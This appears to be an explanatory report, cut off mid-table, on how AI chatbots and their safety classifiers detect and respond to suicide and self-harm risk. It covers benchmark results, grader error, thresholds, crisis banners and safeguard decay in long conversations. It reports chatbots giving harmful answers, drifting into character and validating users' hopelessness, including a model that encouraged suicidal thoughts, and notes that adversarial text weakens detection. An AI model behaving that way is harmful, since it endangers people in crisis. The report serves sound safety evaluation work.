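The models' rankings are more consistent across tests than their rates of harmful answers. Versions of Grok did badly both in single-message tests of the bare model and in long conversations with the public product. Recent OpenAI models ranked near the safer end in three tests, as did Claude models in both of the 2026 tests that ranked them. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than any one percentage.

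### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report a share of answers, while Liao and colleagues report a share of conversations, each of which gives a chatbot many chances to fail. If every answer had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 18% of conversations with 20 answers would contain at least one harmful answer. Real answers aren't independent, since one bad answer may lead to another, but the same model could still appear very safe in one study and fairly unsafe in the other.

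Definitions of failure vary just as much. Supplying method information, writing a farewell note and playing down someone's distress are all failures, but they are not equally dangerous. Some tests focus on failures to offer help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that these were frequent in the DistressBench results. An average across these measures would have no clear meaning.

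Testers also choose hard cases, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. Every simulated user in the crisis-stage study was suicidal, and Transluce included many edge cases. The results therefore don't estimate how often real users at risk receive harmful material. To estimate that, researchers would have to weight the failure rate for each kind of conversation by how common that kind is. Transluce has released an anonymised dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which could help researchers set the weights.

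Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Liao and colleagues gave each simulated user a set path of escalation, so a kind and sensible answer may have changed the conversation less than it would have with a real person. Real people may also stop replying, change the subject or come back days later. Mpathic's psychologists could react more naturally, but they were still playing a part.

Testing through the developer interface adds another uncertainty, because it may omit the app's system prompt, filters and helpline notices. *Between Help and Harm* tested models without any of these. Transluce's comparison of three companies' apps suggests that the omission may affect the content of answers less than expected, though it does affect whether the user sees a crisis banner. Other companies' apps may differ. Testing the public product avoids this problem but makes the cause of a failure harder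 to find. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the harm came from a model's training, its instructions or the design of the app.

### How far to trust a model as grader

The studies with tens of thousands of answers use models to grade them, and these models make mistakes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-4o mini, with two human raters on a five-point scale. The humans were within one point of each other on 95% of the answers. GPT-4o mini was within one point of a human on 84%, so about one grade in six was off by two points or more. It graded too generously about as often as too harshly.

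GPT-4o mini was far more consistent with itself, and its grades hardly changed when it graded the same answer three times. Its results are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

Small grading errors distort the measured rate most when harmful answers are rare. If 0.5% of a model's answers are harmful, a grader that catches all of them but also marks 1% of the safe answers as harmful would produce a rate of about 1.5%, three times the true one. A grader that missed half of the harmful answers but made no other mistakes would produce a rate of 0.25%. The overall rates of the four safest models in *Between Help and Harm* differ by about as much as these errors, so their exact order means little. Such errors are much less likely to explain Grok 4 Fast's 17.5% rate on self-harm messages.

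Even human experts are an imperfect standard. When four of them sorted a sample of 206 messages into the study's crisis categories, any two agreed on only about 66% of the messages on average. GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 74%. Much of the disagreement was over whether messages that hinted at anxiety or risk-taking showed a crisis at all, and the experts rarely confused the other categories. Both human and model graders are therefore likely to be more reliable on blatant failures than on borderline ones, which is a problem now that more of the remaining failures are borderline.

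The size of the grading error in the crisis-stage study is unknown because its six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a single grader may favour some companies' models, and the grader and one of the safest chatbots both came from OpenAI. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may have reacted more strongly to the explicit language of users with a plan. That could explain part of the rise in harmful marks at that stage, but not why GPT-5.5's harmful marks fell.

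The results also go out of date quickly. None of these tests includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, and companies can change a product's safeguards without changing the model's name. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of the year, which would let others repeat the conversations with newer models.

Outside testers who repeat these tests can see the chatbot's answers and any banners, but they generally can't see the classifier's scores. They therefore can't tell whether the classifier missed a risk or flagged it without triggering any visible action.

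## Why can a message be flagged and the answer still go out?

A flagged message can still get a harmful answer because flagging and blocking are separate decisions. The classifier's score may be high enough for the system to log the message but too low to block anything. That score measures how confident the classifier is, not how serious the danger is. The flag may also concern what the user wrote, while the block depends on what the chatbot answers. In some cases, the product may have no rule for what to do with a flag.

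### Logging at one score and blocking at another

A company can set a low threshold for flagging messages because logging a harmless one does not interrupt the user. It has reason to require a higher score before blocking, since a mistaken block cuts off someone who may have needed the answer. If a message scores between the two thresholds, the system flags it and the conversation continues.

A hypothetical example shows how much falls between them. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 500 are concerning and 999,500 are harmless. The company compares a low threshold, a high threshold and no flags at all:

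| | Low threshold | High threshold | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning messages caught | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| Concerning messages missed | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 9,995 | About 500 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 4% | About 38% | None to count |
| Accuracy (share of all messages judged correctly) | 99.0% | 99.93% | 99.95% |

The low threshold wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages. But there are about 2,000 harmless messages for every concerning one, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones 22 to 1.

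Now suppose the company logs messages that score above the low threshold and blocks only those above the high one. It flags 450 of the 500 concerning messages but blocks 300, so it lets 150 flagged messages through. About 9,500 harmless messages fall in the same range of scores as those 150, so blocking everything in that range would stop about 63 harmless messages for every concerning one. In hindsight, though, each of the 150 could look like a warning that the company ignored.

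This is a reason not to block every flagged message, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The low threshold flags about 1% of traffic, so the company could afford to have a slower, more careful model recheck those messages. It could also show a helpline, which does much less damage than a block when the flag is wrong.

One group of researchers raised the threshold for reviewing flagged conversations because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false positives. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash, used a language model to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and ran it four times on each session. For a September batch, clinicians reviewed any session that at least one run had flagged. For a December batch, the researchers required flags from three of the four runs. The clinicians were reviewing past sessions, but a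 company with a live review queue would face the same limit on staff time.

The hypothetical's rate of 500 concerning messages per million is realistic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, the same rate, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, OpenAI's technical paper on its classifier, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in 0.04% of an older sample of user prompts. Their category covered graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

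A tiny share of messages can still involve many people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) puts that at more than 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of rare events. In the hypothetical, a detector that caught every concerning message but wrongly flagged 0.05% of the harmless ones would make concerning messages look twice as common as they are. OpenAI acknowledges that it also has to tolerate some false positives in its own detection to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

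### The 99.8% accuracy claim

In the *Raine* complaint, Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's Moderation API can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". The firm attributes the figure to OpenAI's documentation but does not name a document. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's current developer guide, its 2026 information sheet on the classifier, or the 2024 post announcing the classifier, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The figure's source and what it measured are therefore unclear.

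OpenAI's published results use a different measure, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The score for the general self-harm category is 0.841, and Markov and colleagues reported 0.807 for an earlier version. Neither number is the share of messages the classifier judged correctly, so neither can be used to check the 99.8% figure.

If the 99.8% is ordinary accuracy on real traffic, it is much less impressive than it sounds. In the hypothetical, a classifier with that accuracy would make 2,000 mistakes per million messages, while a system that flagged nothing would make only 500. The classifier could even miss all 500 concerning messages and wrongly flag 1,500 others.

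The same figure would be impressive on a test with equal numbers of concerning and harmless messages, where flagging nothing would be only 50% accurate. But when Nelson and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on two such tests, it was 71% accurate on the first, which included crises outside the classifier's categories, and 89% accurate on the second.

OpenAI's own researchers had warned about accuracy as a measure. To check the people who labelled their training data, Markov and colleagues audited 20 examples in each category, 10 that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 50%. They decided against counting how often labellers and auditors agreed because, when undesired content is rare, "the accuracy can be arbitrarily high due to the abundance of true negatives", meaning harmless examples that everyone correctly passes. The same objection applies to a classifier's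 accuracy, so the 99.8% figure adds little to the parents' case. What the system flagged in Adam Raine's own conversations is more relevant.

### How often classifiers miss risk or raise false alarms

In the larger set of simulated messages tested by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI's classifier caught about 68% of those about suicide and 70% of those about self-harm, both subjects it was designed to cover. It missed the rest even though 91% of all the crisis messages in the set expressed the risk directly. NVIDIA's filter caught more, at 76% and 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless messages.

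The false alarm rate depends heavily on what the harmless messages are about. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged only one of the larger set's 900 messages on everyday health matters, such as appointments, insurance and lab results, but about 10% of the harmless messages in the smaller set on suicide and self-harm.

Nelson and colleagues projected how often the classifier's flags would be right if 0.5% of messages were concerning. The result was about 68% using the error rates from the larger set, but only 4% using those from the smaller one. The 68% figure is imprecise because it rests on a single false positive, and the researchers' range for it runs from 30% to 95%.

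Real chatbot traffic probably resembles the larger set more closely, since most of it has nothing to do with self-harm. But OpenAI estimates that concerning messages are only a tenth as common as the 0.5% assumed in that projection. At that rate, only about one flag in six would be correct, even with the larger set's error rates.

Some measured errors come from how the test posts were labelled. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system in which several language models work together. The system missed 10% of posts from a suicide forum and wrongly flagged about 23% of posts labelled safe. The safe labels were based on the forum where each post appeared, so a post in a depression or anxiety forum counted as safe, however distressing it was. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore have been sensible flags.

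The same problem affects messages that a filter misses. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier of that name, found that the classifier's false negatives on a public test set from OpenAI were first-person accounts of accidents, sports injuries or past self-harm. The researchers argue that passing these is defensible because the writers were describing events, not asking for harmful instructions. That is reasonable for a filter designed to stop dangerous requests, but a filter designed to notice people who may need support should catch an account of past self-harm.

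### A flag on the message and a block on the answer

The automatic blocks OpenAI described in August 2025 applied to ChatGPT's answers. In a system like that, flagging a user's disclosure doesn't make the system more likely to block the answer unless the company deliberately connects the flag to the block.

In OpenAI's service for developers, too, the model "still generates normally" whatever the user's message scores, according to OpenAI. The application has to compare the two results and decide whether to show the answer.

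Suppose a user's disclosure scores 0.95 for self-harm intent. The user then makes an indirect request by asking a factual question that would be unremarkable from someone else, and the chatbot answers in neutral language. If the classifier scores that answer without the conversation before it, the score for self-harm instructions may be 0.05, and the answer goes out. A supportive reply that discusses suicide openly might score higher than this dangerous one.

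Both scores in this example could be correct for the text that the classifier read. The danger comes from the combination, which neither score measures. The system could apply a stricter threshold to answers that follow a disclosure, or give the classifier the earlier messages along with the answer. Lowering the threshold for all answers would work less well, because it would also catch more good answers that mention suicide.

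### Confidence is not severity

OpenAI designed its classifier's scores to estimate how likely a piece of content is to violate the relevant policy, and said at launch that the current version does this more accurately. An unmistakable description of self-harm in a novel could therefore score higher than a vague message from someone in immediate danger. A blocking threshold based on these scores stops the content that the classifier recognises most clearly, which may not be the most dangerous.

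In an August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's filters had let through some content that should have been blocked. It said these gaps "usually happen because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it was tuning the thresholds. OpenAI gave no counts or examples, so outsiders can't check how often this is the cause. In such cases, though, the classifier had assessed the content but rated its severity too low.

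Lowering the threshold works well if most dangerous answers score just below it and most harmless ones score much lower. If mild and severe content get similar scores, a lower threshold blocks more of both. A classifier that measures severity directly would then work better.

Krishnan and colleagues tested how well the scores from OpenAI's public classifier reflect severity. One of them, the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim, sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels:

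| Level | What the post contains | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no clear personal risk | 127 |
| Ideation | Passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress | 54 |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning or urgency | 123 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | 212 |

The researchers then converted the classifier's scores into the same levels and measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold and has a maximum of 1. The classifier separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. Its average F1 across the four levels was only 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. Scores tended to rise with severity, but those for neighbouring levels overlapped too much for any set of thresholds to separate them cleanly.

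The classifier's score for self-harm instructions barely changed with severity. This fits the category's definition, since a person can be in great danger without giving anyone instructions. A block based only on that score would therefore hardly depend on how much danger the user's messages reveal.

Many of the classifier's errors overstated severity. It placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. OpenAI's explanation was that its classifier underestimated severity, but it was discussing blocks in ChatGPT, which mainly apply to answers. Krishnan and colleagues used the public classifier to score people's posts. They also set the cutoffs between levels by hand, and different cutoffs could have shifted the errors toward underestimating severity.

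The response should depend on how severe the risk is. A person with passive thoughts may need supportive conversation and a safety plan, while someone with a plan and the means to carry it out may need a same-day assessment. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Krishnan and colleagues argue that a proportionate response requires grading severity, which a yes-or-no flag can't do.

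General language models did better when the researchers gave them written clinical definitions of the levels. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an average F1 of 0.562 for about $1 per 1,000 posts. It put about four posts in ten at the wrong level, though most of these errors were off by only one level. The comparison favours these models because Kim wrote the definitions, the instructions to the models and the labels. Two other psychiatrists checked only 20 posts, though their ratings never differed from Kim's by more than one level. Two of the three authors, Ahn and Kim, list an affiliation with the company Wondi AI.

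Every post in this test came from a suicide forum, so the 0.86 does not show how well the classifier would detect risk in ordinary messages. A second test used 405 short sentences written by a clinician, some of them unrelated to suicide. On that test, the classifier's F1 for separating lower from higher severity fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it rated too many of the lower-risk sentences as severe.

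### A flag with no action attached

In OpenAI's service for developers, a flag affects the user only if the developer's code acts on it. If the code only saves the result, the user gets the same answer they would have gotten without the flag.

The connection can also fail after someone has built it. OpenAI warns that a check may fail and return an error instead of scores. An application that treats the missing score as a pass will send the answer unchecked. OpenAI also plans to keep updating the classifier and tells developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. If an update lowers the scores for some kinds of message, a rule that used to block those messages could stop doing so, even if the application hasn't changed.

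Some scores are used to improve the classifier rather than to protect the user. Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI took a random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and ran the latest classifier on the sample. People then labelled a selection that included high-scoring examples, and the team used the labels to train the next version. This can make the filter better for later users, but the process includes no step for helping the person who wrote the message.

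A product can therefore have a good classifier and a complete log and still do nothing to help someone at risk. To fix this, the company would have to decide how the product should respond to each kind of flag and then test that it does. Better detection wouldn't help, because the problem isn't a threshold that is too high.

### A crisis banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

Doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested one such action in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The action was showing a banner that read "Help is available" and linked to the 988 crisis line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts.

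The 14 cases came from seven scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as test results. The researchers ran each case 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a misleading opinion about how serious the problem was. The banner never appeared in ten of the cases, which produced 160 answers in total.

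Adding normal test results made the clearest difference. One scenario described a 27-year-old with weeks of suicidal thoughts who had considered a method and was seeking help. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the scenario left out test results and in none when it included normal ones, although normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The other details didn't affect the banner in this scenario.

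In every answer, with or without the test results, the chatbot still advised this patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One answer without a banner said that the results didn't suggest a medical cause for the thoughts. The model had therefore detected the risk, but the product had not offered an immediate link to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted only banners, so their results don't show whether some answers mentioned a helpline in the text.

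The banner also appeared less often when the patient had identified a method. It appeared in one of the six cases with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, compared with three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted relative to clinical severity. The result is worrying, but with so few cases, one more banner in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The effect of the test results is better established, because the researchers compared two versions of the same case.

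The test can't show why the banner failed to appear. The medical details may have made the message look like a routine health question and lowered its score, which would be a false negative. The classifier may instead have flagged the message at a score too low to trigger the banner. The researchers also required the chatbot to choose one of four urgency levels, which is not how most people would ask for help. OpenAI may have changed the product since January.

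## Why do safeguards weaken over a long conversation?

In the ChatGPT Health test, a few lines of normal lab results made a crisis banner disappear. A long conversation can put hundreds of messages between a disclosure and a later question. In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and correctly gets a helpline, but many messages later might get an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how long such conversations were or how often the safeguards failed in them.

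A model doesn't forget its training during a conversation, but the training can have less effect on the next answer. That is one of four separate problems:

- A filter that reads one message at a time misses an indirect request.
- A model that reads the whole conversation gets worse at detecting risk as the text accumulates.
- The preceding conversation comes to influence the answers more than the model's trained caution does.
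- A new chat lacks the warning that the user gave in an earlier one.

### Filters that read one message at a time

A filter that scores each message alone can miss an indirect request even right after a user discloses a risk of self-harm, so conversation length isn't the direct cause of the failure. But longer conversations give people more time to reveal a risk gradually, through hints that each seem minor.

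Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested how much the earlier messages matter. They wrote eight fictional conversations in which a user's risk of suicide rises over five messages. In July and August 2026 they sent them to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Each chatbot received each conversation in three formats, which makes 24 results per format. Trained raters judged whether the chatbot directed the user to suitable help in time:

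| Format | What the chatbot received | Suitable help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | Each message in a new chat, with nothing before it | 10 of 24 |
| Gathered messages | All the user's messages so far, in a new chat, with an instruction to consider them together | 21 of 24 |
| Ordinary chat | The five messages one at a time, with the chatbot's replies in between | 12 of 24 |

The first two rows show what a system loses if it ignores earlier messages. The last row is more surprising because the chatbots could read everything the user had written, as in an ordinary chat, yet did only slightly better than with the latest message alone, so having the earlier warning in the conversation did not ensure that they used it.

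The chatbots differed widely around that average. Across the eight conversations, Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer in the ordinary chat than with the gathered messages, Gemini in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. The result therefore comes mostly from Doubao and is not evidence that ChatGPT ignored earlier messages. The formats also differed in several ways, including the explicit instruction and the absence of the chatbot's own replies, so Liu and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

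Gathering the messages led to more false alarms. The researchers also wrote four conversations about severe distress with no sign of suicide risk. The chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 13 of 60 answers when they received the gathered messages, compared with 7 of 60 when they saw only the latest one.

### Detection gets worse as text accumulates

Liu's conversations were only five messages long. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on much longer ones in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They registered their plan in advance, then inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different depths in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones.

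The depth ranged from 0 to 200 speaker turns. A speaker turn is one person's contribution, so 200 turns is about 100 exchanges. The researchers asked 49 language models and 8 clinicians to decide whether suicidal thoughts were present. The models made 1.4 million judgements in total.

Kalinich and colleagues measured performance with F1, the measure of precision and recall that Krishnan and colleagues also used:

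F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with low precision or low recall gets a low F1 score. Suppose 200 statements are concerning and 200 are harmless. A detector that catches 172 of the concerning ones and wrongly flags 28 harmless ones has a precision and a recall of 0.86, so its F1 is also 0.86.

The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and at 200 turns. In every model family, the models' scores fell as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better overall, but their scores fell too.

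Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. A company choosing a detector would have good reason to prefer one of those eight, even though clinicians perform more steadily. But a company that tests its detector only on short prompts will overestimate how well it works late in a conversation.

F1 also does not show which kind of mistake has become more common. In the example, the score would fall from 0.86 to about 0.73 if the detector caught only 130 of the concerning statements instead of 172, leaving 42 more people without a response. It would fall by about the same amount if the detector still caught 172 but wrongly flagged 100 harmless statements instead of 28.

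The researchers tested 12 of the top models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that changes in F1 depended on the conversations' content as well as their length. F1 dropped most after adversarial text, which is text written to weaken a model's safeguards.

Repeating the instructions after therapy conversations raised the models' F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered a median of 89% of what they had lost. After adversarial text, it raised F1 by a median of 0.08 and recovered only 38% of the loss. These figures imply that F1 had fallen by very roughly 0.13 after therapy conversations and 0.21 after adversarial text.

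The recovery suggests that, in the therapy transcripts, most of the models could still recognise suicidal thoughts but had stopped applying the instruction to look for them. This also makes the results harder to apply to chatbots in use, because Kalinich and colleagues told the models to look for suicidal thoughts, whereas a chatbot well into a conversation is usually doing something else, such as helping with homework. The study measured detection and did not test whether the models' answers became more harmful.

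A dedicated detector may weaken less over a long conversation. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a small classifier reads all the earlier turns and a reasoning model checks the classifier's flags. Psychologists labelled 400 simulated conversations for risk of self-harm or of harm to others. The system caught 92% of the conversations the psychologists considered unsafe and passed 85% of the safe ones, and its performance did not fall as the conversations got longer.

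This doesn't contradict the decline that Kalinich and colleagues found, because only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 turns or more, which the researchers consider too few for firm conclusions. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company.

Their system was weaker at catching risk promptly. Of 264 conversations that the psychologists considered unsafe, it raised its first flag at the same turn as they did in 146, two or more turns late in 55, and apparently never in 21. Every answer before the first flag goes out without the extra protection. Some of the delay arises because the researchers counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist thought so. The psychologists also often disagreed about the exact turn.

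### Trained caution loses influence

A chatbot bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If the conversation has become intimate or the chatbot has started to play a character, it is more likely to continue that way, even where its training favours a cautious answer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, observed this inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave them a direction that separates the two. The model's position along this direction shows how close it is to the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be.

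The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their normal behaviour when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of three language models played the user, and nobody was trying to break their safeguards.

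Lu and colleagues gave models a range of character-playing openings, followed by harmful requests. The models complied more often the further they had drifted from their normal behaviour, and very rarely when they had stayed close to it. Drift does not always cause harm, since a model can play a harmless character. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. It behaved more safely when the researchers kept its activations within their normal range. This is better evidence that drift caused the harm than a correlation would be, though it comes from a single conversation.

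The length of the conversation again mattered less than its content. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. A practical request, such as one for a checklist, tends to keep a model close to its normal behaviour, while an emotional disclosure tends to move it away. Someone in distress may send many emotional disclosures in a row.

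These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, without the safeguards of a consumer product. The study shows how trained caution can lose influence, but it doesn't measure how much that happens in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini today.

### How risk changes from turn to turn

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the models' answers across 810 conversations with simulated users. Their test, SIM-VAIL, covered nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. The conversations had a median of 8 turns and a maximum of 10, counting each user message and its reply as one turn.

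Another model scored every turn for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores tended to rise as the conversations went on. They rose most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. They also rose earlier and more sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify their suffering.

The average rise does not describe every conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four patterns:

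| Pattern | What happened to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Low risk | It stayed low throughout |
| Gradual escalation | It rose a little at a time |
| Early escalation | It rose after the first turn and stayed high |
| Recovery | It rose and then fell |

The recoveries show that a chatbot can correct itself after a bad start, but some failures happen early, without a long conversation. A test that scores only the final answer would miss harmful answers that came before a recovery. Sending only one message would also miss most of a gradual escalation.

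The researchers attribute many of the rises to a loop between user and chatbot. In their example for depression, a user expresses hopelessness and self-blame, and the chatbot affirms that view or treats withdrawing from other people as understandable. The user feels understood but withdraws further, and the chatbot validates that too. Each answer might seem kind on its own. A filter for information about self-harm methods would probably catch little of this, particularly because the researchers had barred the simulated users from asking directly for instructions.

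SIM-VAIL cannot separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of what the user writes. Its simulated users were meant to probe for weaknesses, and their messages may have become more demanding with each turn. Some conversations also ended before the tenth turn, so the averages for later turns come from a slightly different set of conversations. Transluce's simulated conversations were about as short, so neither test provides much evidence about exchanges of hundreds of messages. In SIM-VAIL, newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok, which matches the results of the other 2026 tests.

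### A new chat without the earlier warning

Starting a new chat removes the text that weakened the model's safeguards, but it may also remove the disclosure that signaled risk. Someone might express suicidal intent one evening and make an indirect request in a new chat the next day. If the system carries nothing over from the first chat, even a perfect detector will find no sign of risk in the second.

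In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was researching ways to make the safeguards work across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a later conversation may appear harmless without the context of an earlier one, and the company now uses short notes called safety summaries to carry some of that context over. These notes can't help if the person moves to another company's chatbot.

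Most safety tests don't cover this situation because they start every conversation afresh. *It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint article listed by King's College London, argues that risk often builds up over long exchanges. According to the article, clinicians and public reports describe a minority of users whose conversations seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or suicidal crises. The article criticises safety tests for mainly scoring the end of scripted dialogues of one or a few turns. It adds that a person can deteriorate, for example by losing sleep or withdrawing from other people, without the chatbot ever writing anything overtly unsafe.

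### Adding up flags over many messages

A running count of flags could reveal a risk that no single message makes clear. But the count is hard to interpret without knowing how much the person has written. In this hypothetical example, a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and two people each receive 20 flags in a week:

| | 300 messages | 2,100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| False flags expected if every message is harmless | 3 | 21 |
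| Flags received | 20 | 20 |
| Share of messages flagged | 6.7% | About 1% |
| Chance of 20 or more flags if every message is harmless | Less than 1 in a billion | About 6 in 10 |

A rule that alerted a reviewer at 20 flags would treat both people alike, even though 20 flags are alarming for the first person and expected for the second. It would mostly pick out people who write a lot.

The larger number is realistic for a very heavy user. It equals 300 messages a day for a week, and the *Raine* complaint alleges a similar daily number of chats for April 2025. The weekly count of flags on Adam Raine's conversations is therefore not enough by itself to establish that the flags were correct.

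The alleged rise in self-harm language in his chats is stronger evidence. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint written from the family's side, says that 1.6% of his chats contained such language in January 2025, 11% in March and 17% in April. Heavier use would raise the number of these chats but not their share. The April figures also imply about 350 chats with self-harm language a week, far more than the roughly 20 weekly flags. Either the two figures measure different things or the classifier missed most of that language.

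A useful rule would need to consider at least the number of messages, the classifier's scores, and whether the share of flagged messages is rising for that person. More messages mean more false flags to expect, and twenty scores just above the threshold are weaker evidence than twenty above 90%. A novelist working on a book about suicide might have a high but steady share of flagged messages, while a sudden rise from a low level would be more worrying. The trend doesn't help when someone first opens the chatbot during a crisis, because the system has no earlier messages to compare. One clear disclosure should get a response at once, whatever the total number of flags.

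The chances in the table assume that a false flag on one message has no bearing on the next. That assumption fails in real conversations because one person's messages share a subject and a style. Suppose the 1% average arises because the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the messages from one harmless user in 20, perhaps a nurse or that novelist, and none from the rest. The nurse would then get about 60 false flags in 300 messages, and the chance that a harmless user reaches 20 flags would be about 1 in 20 instead of less than 1 in a billion.

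Missed messages cluster too. If a classifier had an independent 70% chance of catching each concerning message, it would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one of five. But if the person always hints at the risk in a way the classifier doesn't recognise, it may miss all five. Clusters of flags can also exaggerate the evidence. A classifier that reads the earlier messages might flag every message after a single disclosure, and 20 flags would then be one piece of evidence counted 20 times.

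*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly risky messages can cluster within conversations. Psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled 3.7% of the 1,134 user messages as showing a risk of self-harm or of harm to others. If those messages had been scattered at random, about 47% of conversations of average length would have contained at least one, but only 25.4% of the actual conversations did. The researchers caused some of this clustering by asking for both low-risk and high-risk conversations, but real users also differ in how much risk they face.

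Repeated checks of the same text can also accumulate errors. In the September batch of *Beyond Simulations*, the language model checked each session four times and flagged it if any run was positive. It flagged 576 of 10,000 sessions. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 300 of them, so clinicians reviewed the other 276. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 (84%). The remaining 45 were real cases that the classifier had missed, though in 42 of them the Ash model had still referred the user to a crisis line.

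## Why does recognising risk not ensure a safe answer?

The Ash chatbot usually referred users to a crisis line even when its classifier had missed the risk. A model can also recognise a crisis and still answer badly. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that recognising a crisis, refusing to engage and writing a good answer are partly separate processes in a model, so improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

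### How DistressBench scores an answer

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The researchers are from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sent one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others. The researchers ran each model through every conversation three times.

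For each conversation, a clinician listed yes-or-no criteria for a good final answer, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians kept only 531 of its 4,613 criteria word for word. The finished lists contain 6,901 criteria. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

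The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best model met 88.4%. Scores varied much more by type of criterion:

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
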